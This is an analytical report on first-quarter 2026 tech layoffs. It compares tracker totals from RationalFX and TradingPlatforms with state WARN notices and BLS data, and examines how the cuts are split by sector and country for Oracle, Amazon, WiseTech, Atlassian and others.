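Other compilations have different totals, mainly because they treat two versions of a notice differently or leave out a state. In Washington, the first version of Oracle's notice listed 491 job cuts, the number RTÉ reported. The later figure of 475 is probably a correction. WARN Firehose's *Oracle Layoffs & WARN Notices* lists both, as if Oracle had cut 966 jobs in Seattle.

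LayoffTracker (2026) has two entries for Valhalla, New York, one of 34 layoffs and one of 62, with the same leaving date. The larger number may replace the smaller one, or the two may cover different people. *Oracle cuts over 600 Bay Area jobs in new waves of layoffs* (Avalos, 2026) reports 312 job cuts in Redwood City, based on Oracle's letter, two more than the state's list. Using the higher figure wherever the sources differ, and counting both New York entries, raises the total only to 1,830.

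That is about 7% of RationalFX's figure. The gap doesn't show that RationalFX was wrong, because most of the layoffs would not have required a notice. Before the cuts, 64% of Oracle's staff worked outside the United States, where the law doesn't apply.

Many more layoffs in the United States probably fell below the federal thresholds for filing a notice, since Oracle's sales and services staff work all over the country. WARNact lists no notice from Texas, although Oracle has its headquarters in Austin. The company could have dismissed several hundred people from a large office there without having to file one.

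Stricter state rules explain some of the smaller notices. The Santa Monica notice covers exactly 50 jobs, the minimum for which California requires notice, and New York requires notice for smaller layoffs than federal law does.

Remote workers are harder to place, because the notice thresholds apply to a single site and these employees don't go to one. Oracle grouped them with Seattle in its Washington notice. SightsIn Plus (2026), a personnel-management publication, reports an unproven allegation by some dismissed workers that Oracle changed their job classifications shortly before the layoffs to avoid having to give notice. If many employees officially worked from home, fewer would count towards the threshold at any office.

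Oracle's American workforce shrank by about 9,000 in the year to 31 May 2026, according to its annual report. WARNact lists 2,629 jobs in all of Oracle's notices since May 2025, and at most about 1,400 of those could have ended by 31 May 2026. Resignations account for part of the difference, but even with a generous allowance for them, thousands of layoffs may never have appeared in a state database.

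### How many of the jobs were in India?

According to press reports, the largest group of people Oracle laid off, 10,000 to 12,000, worked in India. None of the reports names a source who could have known this.

Business Today attributed its figure of about 12,000 job cuts in India to unnamed "media reports". Three days later, eWeek's *Oracle Axes Up to 12,000 Jobs in India, Its Biggest Hub* (2026) gave a range of 10,000 to 12,000, qualified with "reportedly". IBTimes UK's *Oracle Cuts 30,000 Jobs Globally in Sudden AI Pivot* called the 12,000 an estimate and compared it with Oracle's estimated workforce of 30,000 in India. All three articles may rely on the same original claim.

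Business Today had the figure of 12,000 by 11:28 p.m. Indian time on 31 March, less than 18 hours after the emails. Nobody outside the company could have counted that many dismissals so quickly. Someone inside Oracle may have leaked the number, or employees may have guessed it from what they saw in their own teams. The same reports included a prediction, which IBTimes UK attributed to affected employees, that another round would follow within a month. LayoffCheck's page, which shows Oracle's share price for 5 June, lists no round after the notices of 1 April.

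If both of IBTimes UK's estimates were right, Oracle dismissed 40% of its Indian staff in one morning. That would be a far deeper cut than the company made elsewhere, since its workforce outside the United States shrank by 12% over the year.

The 12% fall in staff outside the United States was also 12,000 people. Layoffs of 12,000 in India would account for all of it, leaving nothing for the cuts in Canada, Mexico and Uruguay in March or in Romania the previous autumn. Oracle could still have cut that many in India if it hired several thousand people abroad during the year, or if some of the dismissed Indian employees were serving notice on 31 May and still counted as staff. The staff numbers are easily consistent with several thousand layoffs in India, but 12,000 is close to the most they allow.

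RationalFX assigns layoffs to the country where the company is headquartered, so it counts all of Oracle's cuts, its largest US entry, as American. If press estimates are roughly right, 40% to 48% of those jobs were in India.

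## Which parts of the tech industry were hit?

Cloud companies and online marketplaces made 59% of the job cuts in the TradingPlatforms count, but about seven in eight of those cuts were at Oracle or Amazon. If those two companies are excluded, the ranking of the sectors depends largely on how a few other employers are classified.

IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026), an Indian news-agency report, listed only the two largest sectors. The table below lists all ten, from the TradingPlatforms release that IT Edge News printed. The last two columns come from the company figures in TradingPlatforms' releases.

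| Sector | Companies | Cuts | Share of 80,117 | Largest employer | Its share of the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and SaaS | 6 | 28,390 | 35.4% | Oracle | 89% |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 6 | 18,769 | 23.4% | Amazon | 85% |
| Blockchain and crypto | 9 | 4,499 | 5.6% | Block | 89% |
| Hardware and electronics | 7 | 4,213 | 5.3% | ams OSRAM | 47% |
| Telecommunications | 3 | 2,943 | 3.7% | Ericsson | 65% |
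| Social media | 3 | 2,897 | 3.6% | Meta | 76% |
| Logistics | 1 | 2,000 | 2.5% | WiseTech Global | 100% |
| Health technology | 3 | 1,641 | 2.0% | CoverMyMeds | 91% |
| Video games | 8 | 1,614 | 2.0% | Epic Games | about 62% |
| Electric vehicles | 3 | 1,520 | 1.9% | not named | – |
| Everything else | – | 11,631 | 14.5% | – | – |

In at least eight of the ten sectors, a single company made more than half of the cuts.

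The release doesn't break down the other 11,631 cuts. Since the ten listed sectors are supposed to be those with the most layoffs, no other sector can have more than 1,520, so the remainder must cover at least eight more sectors. It probably includes the cuts at Autodesk, the design-software company. RationalFX lists about 1,000 of them, too many to fit under cloud and SaaS, where the four companies TradingPlatforms names account for all but 136 of the cuts.

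The social media figure seems to be slightly out of date. It is the sum of 2,200 cuts at Meta, 677 at Pinterest and 20 at X (formerly Twitter). But the longer TradingPlatforms text in Oman Observer gives about 2,400 cuts for Meta and roughly 3,100 for the sector. TradingPlatforms probably updated Meta's entry and forgot to update the table.

### The ranking without Oracle and Amazon

Excluding Oracle lowers the cloud and SaaS total from 28,390 job cuts to 3,136, and excluding Amazon lowers the e-commerce total from 18,769 to 2,769. Without both companies, crypto would rank first, hardware second, cloud and SaaS third, and e-commerce sixth, behind telecoms and social media.

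Most of the remaining cloud cuts were at Atlassian (1,600), Salesforce (1,000) and Workday (400). In e-commerce, a later TradingPlatforms release, printed in African Eye Report's *Tech Sector Layoffs Nearing 100K in the first 4 Months* (2026), listed the other main employers as Ocado (1,000 cuts), eBay (800), and the Indian online retailer Flipkart and the ticketing site Eventbrite (500 each). Those add up to 2,800, slightly more than the April figure allows. Flipkart's count may have risen between the two releases, because Business Today had earlier put its cuts at around 300.

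Removing the largest employer from only two sectors makes the comparison slightly unfair. Crypto without Block has 499 cuts, and hardware without ams OSRAM has 2,213. If we remove the largest employer from every sector, cloud and e-commerce again have the most cuts, but by margins of a few hundred jobs.

The order of the top two also depends on the uncertain figure for Oracle. Cloud and SaaS leads e-commerce by 9,621 layoffs. It would still lead by more than 4,000 if Oracle laid off 20,000 people, but e-commerce would be first if Oracle laid off 12,000, which is also consistent with the company's staff numbers.

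A single announcement can change the ranking of sectors. When Meta announced 8,000 further cuts later in April, the social media total rose to about 12,100 and the sector moved up to third place.

### One company, one sector

TradingPlatforms assigns all of a company's cuts to one sector, much as RationalFX assigns them all to one country. This avoids counting anyone twice, but a sector total reflects the employers' main business and may have little to do with the jobs they cut. For example, the clinical terminologists Oracle laid off in Kansas City count as cloud and SaaS, even though the table has a separate sector for health technology.

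The e-commerce total of 18,769 includes all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts, although they were spread over its retail, cloud and advertising divisions in unknown proportions. If each division accounted for a third, e-commerce would drop to about 8,100 cuts and cloud would rise to about 33,700. E-commerce would still rank second, and would lose that place only if more than 14,270 of Amazon's cuts were outside retail. The ranking is therefore fairly safe, but the total could easily be twice the number of e-commerce jobs actually cut.

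Block's classification matters more because it accounts for 4,000 of the 4,499 crypto cuts, yet it is mainly a payments company. It owns Square, which handles card payments for shops, and the consumer payments service Cash App. In the text carried by Africa Eye Report, RationalFX called Block a "fintech firm" (short for financial technology) and mentioned bitcoin only among the newer areas Block was investing in. TradingPlatforms itself wrote of Block's "AI-powered financial tools".

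The next table moves Block to a financial technology sector. Its rows are sorted by the last column, which also leaves out Oracle and Amazon.

| Sector | As published | Block moved | Block moved, no Oracle or Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and electronics | 4,213 | 4,213 | 4,213 |
| Financial technology | – | at least 4,000 | at least 4,000 |
| Cloud and SaaS | 28,390 | 28,390 | 3,136 |
| Telecommunications | 2,943 | 2,943 | 2,943 |
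| Social media | 2,897 | 2,897 | 2,897 |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | 18,769 | 18,769 | 2,769 |
| Logistics | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Health technology | 1,641 | 1,641 | 1,641 |
| Video games | 1,614 | 1,614 | 1,614 |
| Electric vehicles | 1,520 | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| Blockchain and crypto | 4,499 | 499 | 499 |

Crypto falls from third place to last. Some of the 11,631 unclassified cuts may belong to other payments and banking companies. If more than 213 do, financial technology is ahead of hardware in the last column.

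The sectors also overlap. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, is under cloud and SaaS. WiseTech and CoverMyMeds make software too, but TradingPlatforms files WiseTech under logistics and CoverMyMeds under health technology, presumably because of who their customers are. Moving those two and Autodesk to cloud and SaaS would raise that sector's total without Oracle from 3,136 to 7,636, or to 6,136 without CoverMyMeds' doubtful 1,500. On that broader definition, software was the hardest-hit sector in the full count, and it was well ahead of every other sector when both Oracle and Amazon are left out. If only Oracle is left out, e-commerce is still far ahead.

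### Video games

Epic Games, the American maker of Fortnite, made most of the cuts in video games. In a memo to staff on 24 March, which Epic published as *Today's layoffs*, chief executive Tim Sweeney said the company was dismissing more than 1,000 people. A spokesperson said this was about 20% of the workforce (WHIO, 2026).

Sweeney said Epic made the layoffs because people had been playing Fortnite less since 2025 and the company was spending "significantly more than we're making". Epic had also found more than $500 million of savings in contracting, marketing and unfilled posts. He also listed problems that affect the whole industry, including weaker spending and consoles that sell less well than the previous generation. He said the layoffs "aren't related to AI".

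The French publisher Ubisoft (2026) described similar pressures on 21 January, saying that the market for big-budget games had become more selective while the games cost more to make. It cancelled six games, including a remake of *Prince of Persia: The Sands of Time*, and delayed seven others. It also closed its studios in Halifax and Stockholm and restructured three more. The company expected an operating loss of about €1 billion for the year to March, of which about €650 million came from writing down the value of games it had cancelled or delayed.

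Ubisoft planned to cut its annual fixed costs by another €200 million over two years, but it didn't say how many jobs this would eliminate or how many people had worked at the closed studios. It gave a number only for its French headquarters, where it had begun consulting employee representatives about cutting 200 jobs through voluntary departures, according to its sales report of 12 February (Ubisoft, 2026).

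Layoffs are hard to count from announcements this vague, so TradingPlatforms' total of 1,614 for games may be too low. That total leaves only about 600 cuts for Ubisoft and six other companies. A general tracker probably also misses many small studios, whose layoffs rarely make the business news. Another 400 or so cuts would be enough to move games from ninth place to seventh in the published table.

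### Crypto exchanges

Two exchanges, where customers buy and sell digital currencies, made most of the crypto job cuts outside Block. Gemini, an American exchange, cut about 200 jobs, and Crypto.com, based in Singapore, cut about 180. The other six companies in the sector cut around 120 in total.

Gemini's founders, Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss, announced on 5 February that the company was cutting roughly 25% of its staff and leaving the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia. In *Gemini 2.0*, Winklevoss and Winklevoss (2026) argued that AI had made each engineer far more productive and that a smaller company would be faster. They also wrote that the foreign markets had been hard to win and that demand there didn't justify the cost.

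Gemini's job cuts turned out to be larger than 25% of its workforce. FStech's *Gemini to cut quarter of workforce and exit UK, EU and Australia* (2026) reported up to 200 job losses, or up to 31% of the 650 people Gemini employed at the end of 2025. In its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), on 20 March, the company put the reduction at roughly 30% and its staff on 1 March at about 445.

The fall in the price of bitcoin probably mattered more to Gemini's job cuts than the founders' announcement suggests. Bitcoin was trading below $75,000, down from a record of $126,251 in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Winklevoss twins' Gemini cuts staff amid bitcoin downturn*. The founders referred only in passing to "the current crypto market", but on the March call interim finance chief Danijela Stojanovic said the fall had put "real pressure" on trading volumes and fees. Gemini lost $582.8 million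 in 2025 on net revenue of $174 million, although much of the loss was on paper.

The timing also weakens the AI explanation. Tyler Winklevoss said on the call that AI coding tools had become central to Gemini's work only in December 2025. By then the workforce had already shrunk from about 1,100 in 2022 to 650, though AI may have made the latest cut easier.

Crypto.com also gave AI as its reason. On 19 March it said it was building AI into the whole business and could therefore manage with 12% fewer people, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto.com Cuts 12% of Staff and Pins Job Losses on AI Push* (2026). Chief executive Kris Marszalek wrote that companies that did not make this change immediately "will fail". Shein (2026), in *Crypto.com Cuts 12% of Workforce*, noted that companies across the crypto business were cutting costs at the time. It is unclear from Crypto.com's statement how much of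 the cut was due to AI and how much to the weak market.

### Salesforce, Workday and eBay

The software companies and eBay made smaller cuts relative to their size, and none of them presented the cuts as a response to losses.

Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, never announced its cuts. HR Katha's *Has Salesforce cut up to 1000 jobs?* (2026) cited media reports of fewer than 1,000 job cuts, which TradingPlatforms rounded up to 1,000. The cuts reached marketing, product management, data analytics and the team behind Agentforce, the company's AI product, according to Outlook Business' *Salesforce Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs in A Month, Rejig Hits Agentforce Team*. Salesforce had meanwhile raised its revenue and profit forecasts.

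In a later release, TradingPlatforms instead said the Salesforce cuts fell on customer support and sales teams as the company brought in more AI. It may have confused them with an earlier reduction. Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said in 2025 that AI agents had helped shrink the company's support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000.

Workday said in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 4 February, that it would eliminate about 2% of its workforce, mainly people in customer operations who didn't bring in revenue. Bloomberg's *Workday to Cut About 400 Employees Focused on Customer Support* (2026) put the number at about 400. Workday said it would keep hiring in other areas, including jobs that bring in revenue, and it didn't mention AI in the filing.

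Workday's layoff cost less than the $135 million total for its reorganisation. About $80 million of that total was a write-down of office space and other assets. Severance and benefits came to about $40 million, or $100,000 per person.

EBay announced on 26 February that it was cutting about 800 jobs, 6% of its full-time staff, to match its structure to its "strategic priorities", according to Bloomberg's *EBay Is Laying Off About 800 Workers, 6% of Global Workforce* (2026). It too planned to keep hiring in key areas. Eurofound's *eBay, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) lists AI and the purchase of Depop, an app for selling second-hand clothes, among those priorities. TradingPlatforms says Depop cost $1.2 billion. About 50 of the jobs were in Dublin, where eBay has its European headquarters. They made up about 5% of its staff in Ireland, close to the worldwide share, so the company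 doesn't seem to have singled out Dublin.

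## How many of the cuts were in the United States?

Nobody has published a count of the tech jobs cut in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. RationalFX's figure of 59,510 includes all the jobs cut by 54 companies headquartered there, wherever the jobs were. If Oracle's cuts alone are divided between countries in line with the change in its staff numbers, the American total falls to about 45,000 and the American share of all cuts falls from 76% to 57%.

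### The published share

RationalFX's end-of-quarter release, which IT Edge News printed, gives the American share as 76.7% instead of the correct 75.8%. A 76.7% share would mean about 60,250 cuts at American companies, about 740 more than the firm counted. RationalFX didn't explain the difference, which is too small to change any conclusion.

The mistake is easy to miss because TradingPlatforms' percentage is very similar. TradingPlatforms counted 61,650 cuts at American companies, which is 77.0% of its total of 80,117. *Global tech layoffs cross 80K in Q1 amid AI shift* (Kumar, 2026) correctly reported this share as nearly 77%.

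The American share moved much more than this during the quarter. It was 80% in RationalFX's February release, when Amazon made up more than half of the worldwide total. By 9 March it had dropped to 68%, because foreign companies had added about 8,400 cuts and American ones about 6,200. Oracle's 25,000 cuts then raised it to 76%.

The large American majority in the published figures comes from two employers, Oracle and Amazon. Excluding Oracle, American companies made 64% of the quarter's cuts. Excluding both, they made 49%, or 18,256 of 37,303.

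### Jobs at American companies and jobs in America

RationalFX's figure for India shows the effect of counting by headquarters. The firm lists only 1,620 cuts there, at six companies that include Flipkart, the electric-scooter maker Ola Electric and the outsourcing company HGS. Press estimates of Oracle's layoffs in India range from 10,000 to 12,000, and even a quarter of the lower estimate would exceed RationalFX's total for the country.

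Amazon also cut jobs abroad, but RationalFX counts them as American. An email that an Amazon executive sent to staff too early, on the eve of the January announcement, referred to affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026). RTÉ reported that 300 Amazon jobs were also at risk in Ireland.

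The firm's own wording encouraged confusion between cuts made in the United States and cuts made by companies based there. TechNode Global (2026) accurately reported from the February release that 24,600 cuts "came from U.S.-based tech companies", but listed them under a heading about the countries with the most layoffs. The March text carried by The Manila Times described the American cuts as "occurring in the United States", then attributed them in the next sentence to 43 "US-based companies".

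By April, journalists outside Tom's Hardware had also dropped the distinction between US employers and US jobs. TweakTown wrote that 76.7% of the cuts "occurred in the United States", and TechRadar's *Nearly 80,000 tech workers have already lost their jobs in 2026* (2026) reported that about three-quarters "occurred in the US alone". Both outlets, like Tom's Hardware, were working from Nikkei Asia's story. Ben's Bites summarized that story as "with the US accounting for 76.7%", which could refer to either the employers or the jobs.

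### Dividing Oracle's cuts between countries

Oracle's cuts can be roughly corrected because the company reports its American and foreign staff separately. Before the cuts, 36% of its staff were in the United States (Oracle, 2025). But its workforce shrank by 21,000 over the following year, and the United States accounted for 9,000 of that decline, or 43% (Oracle, 2026).

If Oracle's layoffs followed the same pattern, about 10,800 of the 25,254 job cuts RationalFX lists for Oracle were in the United States and about 14,400 were elsewhere. The table compares this split with three other ways of assigning Oracle's cuts to locations, and uses RationalFX's locations for every other company.

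| How Oracle's cuts are placed | Oracle's cuts in the US | All cuts in the US | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the US, as RationalFX counts them | 25,254 | 59,510 | 75.8% |
| 12,000 in India, the rest in the US | 13,254 | 47,510 | 60.5% |
| In line with the fall in headcount | 10,823 | 45,079 | 57.4% |
| In line with where staff worked before the cuts | 9,042 | 43,298 | 55.1% |

The third row assumes that layoffs were distributed across countries in the same way as the net change in headcount. They may not have been, because hiring, resignations and the autumn layoffs also affected the headcount. About 1,200 dismissed Americans were still on the payroll at the end of May, but counting them as gone raises the American share of all cuts only to 58%.

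The uncertainty about Oracle's total has little effect on the American share of the cuts. The share would be 60% if Oracle laid off 12,000 people instead of 25,254, and 57% if it laid off 30,000. The number of American jobs cut would change much more, from about 39,000 to about 47,000.

The American share is probably too high because it still includes any cuts the other companies made abroad. Amazon, Block and Meta together made 22,200 cuts, and if about 26% of those were abroad, the American share would fall below half of the worldwide total. Amazon has the largest effect, since every 10% of its cuts made abroad would lower the American share by two percentage points.

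Foreign companies' layoffs in the United States have the opposite effect. For example, Atlassian gave notice of 63 job cuts in Bellevue, near Seattle, according to WARN Firehose's *Washington Layoffs* (2026), and RationalFX counts those as Australian. But foreign companies made only 19,047 cuts. If a tenth of those were in the United States, they would add about 1,900 cuts to the American total, or 2.4 percentage points to the American share. The true share is probably between 50% and 60%, though nobody has the data to confirm it.

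RationalFX's rule is still better for some purposes. Executives at American companies decided on about three-quarters of the cuts, including those in India and Ireland. That makes 59,510 the relevant figure for whose strategy or spending plans drove the layoffs, though it is a poor guide to how many Americans lost their jobs. The rule is also practical, because Amazon gave only a worldwide total and Oracle gave none. Anyone sorting layoffs by workplace would have to guess the location of more than half of them.

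### Washington state and California

State WARN notices are the best evidence of where in the United States the cuts fell, although many layoffs fall below the filing thresholds. Amazon filed its largest notice in Washington state, where it has its main headquarters. The notice listed 2,198 corporate employees, including more than 1,400 in Seattle and more than 600 in Bellevue, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. That is 14% of Amazon's 16,000 cuts and about 4% of its corporate staff in the Seattle area.

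Software developers were the largest group in the Washington notice, and more than half of the jobs were in product and engineering teams. The notice also listed many managers and senior managers, which fits Amazon's stated aim of removing layers. *US WARN layoff notices* dates the filing to 30 January, two days after Amazon told its staff. Departures were to begin on 28 April and continue until late June.

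Amazon's layoff notices in California covered more than 1,000 corporate workers at 27 offices, according to an SFGate article quoted in Briefly's *Huge Amazon layoff hits 27 California offices*. The news aggregator Particle News reports that 769 of them were in the San Francisco Bay Area, including 272 in Sunnyvale, 233 in Santa Clara and 103 in San Francisco.

Some websites give a far higher number for California because they include workers at the grocery shops Amazon was closing at the same time. CaliforniaWarn's *Amazon Layoffs* lists 4,865 workers, including 215 and 201 at two Los Angeles locations that were closing and were probably shops. TechRepublic's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Thousands Across Multiple States as Fresh Stores Close* (2026) also described office and grocery layoffs together, in Washington, California, New York and Maryland. Amazon's 16,000 covers only corporate jobs, so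 comparing it with a total that includes shop workers would make California's share look nearly five times too large.

Meta's notices cover a larger share of its first-quarter cuts than Amazon's do. In January, Meta told Washington state that it would lay off about 331 people from 20 March as part of a 10% cut at Reality Labs (FOX 13 Seattle, *Meta to lay off about 331 employees in Washington state*). Nearly 100 of them worked remotely. A later notice covered 168 more people from 8 May (FOX 13 Seattle, *Meta plans to lay off 168 workers in WA starting in May*).

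Layoff Alert, another site that compiles WARN notices, lists 124 Meta jobs in Burlingame, California, and 74 in Sunnyvale, California, all ending in late May. The notices are due 60 days in advance, so Meta must have filed both by the end of March, before it announced its much larger round of cuts.

The next table sets these notices beside Oracle's. The California figures for Amazon and Meta are minimums.

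| Company | Cuts worldwide (RationalFX) | In Washington state notices | In California notices | Both states' share of the company's cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 25,254 | 475 | 702 | 5% |
| Amazon | 16,000 | 2,198 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Meta | 2,200 | 499 | 198 | 32% |
| All three | 43,454 | 3,172 | 1,900 | 12% |

The notices in these two states therefore account for only about one in eight of the three companies' cuts. The rest were in other states, at American sites with too few cuts to require a notice, or abroad, and the notices don't show how many were in each group.

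Washington state has more of these cuts than California, mainly because of Amazon, but California leads when other tech employers are included. Nickelsburg (2026), in *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country*, reported that Revelio Labs put Washington's tech layoffs at over 11,000 in the year to April 2026, second only to California's.

A few large employers account for much of Washington's total. Amazon gave notice of 2,303 corporate layoffs there in October and 2,198 in January, together about 41% of Revelio's figure. Amazon's true share is lower if Revelio dates layoffs by when people leave, because most of the January group were due to leave after April. Microsoft also laid off more than 3,200 people in the state during 2025, according to GeekWire, though some may have left before Revelio's period began.

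Notices for early 2026 are just as concentrated. By mid-May, Washington employers had reported more than 4,000 layoffs in the information sector, which covers much of the tech industry, according to local workforce agency figures in Nickelsburg's article. Notices from Amazon, Oracle and Meta total almost four-fifths of that number.

Duplicate notices can distort Washington's figures. WARN Firehose reports that employers gave notice to 2,103 workers there in March, 72% more than a year earlier, but its total includes both versions of Oracle's notice. Without the larger one, the total is 1,612 and the increase is about 32%.

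Revelio's chief economist, Lisa Simon, also told Nickelsburg that layoffs nationally had averaged about 2,000 a month between 2015 and 2019 and were now "more like 6,000". That pace would mean 18,000 in a quarter, less than a third of RationalFX's 59,510. An unusually bad first quarter in 2026 could explain part of the gap, as could layoffs that the trackers find and Revelio misses. This is weak evidence, but it also suggests that 59,510 is too high for the United States alone.

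Simon thought the hiring slowdown had affected tech workers more than the layoffs had. Amazon still advertised more jobs in Washington than any other company, while Microsoft's openings there fell 46% in a month.

### How do the cuts compare with official layoff figures?

Official layoff figures for the information sector are nearly three times RationalFX's American total. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimates that the sector had 50,000 "layoffs and discharges" in January, 53,000 in February and 60,000 in March, or 163,000 for the quarter. These estimates come from a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces across the economy.

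The BLS category is much broader than a layoff tracker's. It includes people fired for misconduct or poor performance and people whose short-term or seasonal jobs ended, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). It also covers employers of every size, while the trackers mostly cover companies large enough to make the news or file a WARN notice.

The BLS estimated about 5.3 million layoffs and discharges across the American economy in the quarter. Even if all 59,510 cuts counted by RationalFX had been in the United States, they would have been 1.1% of that total.

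The information sector also doesn't match the tech industry. It includes software publishers, telecoms companies, data centres and search engines, but also newspapers, film studios, broadcasters and libraries. Many tech workers fall outside it, because firms that design computer systems for clients are counted under professional and business services, chipmakers under manufacturing, and online shops under retail. CaliforniaWarn lists Amazon under retail trade, and WARN Firehose's Washington page seems to list one version of Oracle's notice under information and technology and the other under professional services.

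A Gallup survey avoids this problem by asking people which industry they worked in. James and Pendell (2026), in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, found that 13% of Americans who were unemployed because of a layoff had worked in technology, compared with 6% of people with jobs. Tech workers seem to have been unusually likely to be laid off, or slower to find new work. But the survey can't be used to check the number of cuts in the quarter, because it includes people who had lost their jobs a year or more earlier.

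The BLS figures also suggest that layoffs were rising, although by how much is uncertain. The agency first estimated 66,000 layoffs and discharges in the information sector for March, up from 36,000 a year earlier. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, noted that the sector's monthly layoff rate had risen from 1.3% to 2.4% of employment, the largest increase of any sector.

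The BLS later lowered its March estimate to 60,000 and the rate to 2.2%. The revised rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than a year earlier, barely more than the 0.8-point increase in professional and business services. Monthly changes are even less reliable. On the first estimate, the sector's rate rose by half a point between February and March, less than the 0.7 points needed for statistical significance according to the BLS's *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026).

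Even perfectly accurate BLS figures for the information sector could not have confirmed RationalFX's first-quarter total, because the BLS counts people when they leave the payroll. Most of the Americans in RationalFX's two largest entries, Oracle and Amazon, were due to leave after the end of March, so they would appear in the second-quarter figures.

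## How did the cuts fall in other countries?

Companies based outside the United States made 19,047 of the 78,557 cuts in RationalFX's count. RationalFX assigns each company's cuts to the country where it has its headquarters, so most national figures depend on one or two employers, and many of the jobs were in other countries. Austria ranks second outside the United States with 2,000 cuts, all by one company that planned to eliminate jobs mainly in Germany and Asia and expected its Austrian site to grow.

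The table gives the full list from RationalFX's end-of-quarter release, which IT Edge News printed. Some of the figures for individual employers come from TradingPlatforms.

| Headquarters country | Cuts | Companies | Largest employer | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4,450 | 4 | WiseTech Global | 45% |
| Austria | 2,000 | 1 | ams OSRAM | 100% |
| Sweden | 1,938 | – | Ericsson | 98% |
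| Netherlands | 1,700 | 1 | ASML | 100% |
| India | 1,620 | 6 | – | – |
| Israel | 1,539 | 7 | – | – |
| Singapore | 1,196 | 3 | Livspace | 84% |
| United Kingdom | 1,050 | – | Ocado | 95% |
| Spain | 750 | – | – | – |
| France | 259 | – | – | – |
| Czech Republic | 250 | – | – | – |
| Germany | 200 | – | – | – |
| China | 150 | – | – | – |
| Japan | 70 | – | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | – | – | – |
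| Not listed | 1,870 | – | – | – |

Five companies (WiseTech, ams OSRAM, Ericsson, ASML and Atlassian) made 48% of all the cuts outside the United States. Adding Livspace, Ocado and Telstra raises the share to 62%. Besides WiseTech, the Australian employers that made cuts were Atlassian with 1,600, the telecoms company Telstra with 650, and Envato, an online marketplace for design templates, with 200.

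The listed countries and the United States account for only 76,687 cuts, and RationalFX doesn't say where the other 1,870 belong. Some may be Canadian, since the firm calls Australia the hardest-hit country "outside North America" and gives no figure for Canada. Others may belong to Argentina and the British Virgin Islands, which RationalFX named in February (Dayanand, 2026, *Tech layoffs top 30,000 in 2026. Worst hit countries revealed*) but not at the end of the quarter. Many companies register in the British Virgin Islands but few employ anyone there, so RationalFX may sometimes have treated a company's legal address as its headquarters.

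The unlisted cuts could also include many from a single omitted country. Inshorts' *Which countries saw the most tech layoffs since the start of 2026?* (2026) reproduced RationalFX's country figures from early March without Austria, although the total already included the Austrian company ams OSRAM. The listed countries' cuts added up to 2,719 fewer than the total, and ams OSRAM's 2,000 cuts probably made up most of that gap. If one country accounted for all 1,870 cuts missing from the country figures at the end of March, it would rank fourth outside the United States.

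### Where the jobs were

For six of these companies, published information from the company or local reporting is detailed enough to compare the country RationalFX used for each with where the jobs were.

| Company | Counted under | Cuts counted | Jobs in that country | Jobs elsewhere | When the jobs go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseTech Global | Australia | 2,000 | about 200 by May | the rest, including the US | early 2026 to mid-2027 |
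| Atlassian | Australia | 1,600 | about 480 | North America 640, India 250, others 230 | by June 2026 |
| Telstra | Australia | 650 | about 650 | none, but some work moves to India | mostly by June 2026 |
| ams OSRAM | Austria | 2,000 | none reported | Asia 1,000, Europe 1,000 (mainly Germany) | 2026 to 2028 or 2029 |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 1,900 | about 1,600 | 300 unexplained | end of 2026 to mid-2027 |
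| ASML | Netherlands | 1,700 | about 1,500 | about 200, in the US | by the end of 2026 |
| All six | | 9,850 | about 4,430 | | |

On these figures, 45% of the jobs were in the country RationalFX listed for them. The share rises to about half if the unexplained Ericsson jobs were in Sweden and WiseTech cuts more of its Australian staff. On the companies' own timetables (last column), most of these people still had their jobs when the quarter ended.

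The logistics-software company WiseTech announced on 25 February that it would probably cut about 2,000 roles by mid-2027. According to WiseTech Global's *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026), it planned to shrink its product-development and customer-service teams by up to half. Chief executive Zubin Appoo said AI had ended the era in which engineers mainly wrote code by hand. The cuts extended to e2open, an American supply-chain software company that WiseTech bought in August 2025.

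WiseTech didn't give a breakdown of the 2,000 job cuts by country. It had about 7,000 employees in 40 countries, according to Reuters' *WiseTech to axe a third of global workforce in two‑year AI pivot* (2026). Australia's share of the cuts seems to have been fairly small. About three months after the announcement, the company earmarked almost 200 Australian staff for redundancy, according to Information Age's *Sacked WiseTech staff banned from four rival firms*.

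More Australians may lose their jobs, but the size of the company's Australian workforce limits how many. Professionals Australia's *‘People are terrified’* says that just over 590 people, more than half of the company's Australian technical workforce, had signed a petition against its handling of the cuts. That workforce therefore numbered less than about 1,200, and cutting half of it would eliminate fewer than 600 jobs, plus any in Australian customer service that the union didn't count as technical.

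Many of the jobs that WiseTech Global cut were probably also in countries with lower salaries. In its results for the year to June 2026, *WTC record revenue, up 79%, exceeds guidance EBITDA, up 54%* (2026), the company said it had removed about 1,200 roles worldwide and was saving $34 million a year as a result. That is only about $28,000 per role. The savings probably exclude pay that WiseTech records as an investment in its software, and it records about half of its development spending this way. Even if the figure is doubled to allow for this, it is still less than one would expect for Australian software developers.

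Atlassian, the workplace-software company, cut about 1,600 people in March, or 10% of its staff. A spokesperson said 40% of the affected roles were in North America, 30% in Australia and 16% in India, according to LeadDev's *Atlassian cuts 1,600 jobs as AI reshapes tech skills* (2026). The rest were in Japan, the Philippines, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. RationalFX counted all the cuts as Australian, although more of them were in North America. TradingPlatforms did the same, even though its own release, carried by African Eye Report, said the cuts fell in Australia, the United States and India.

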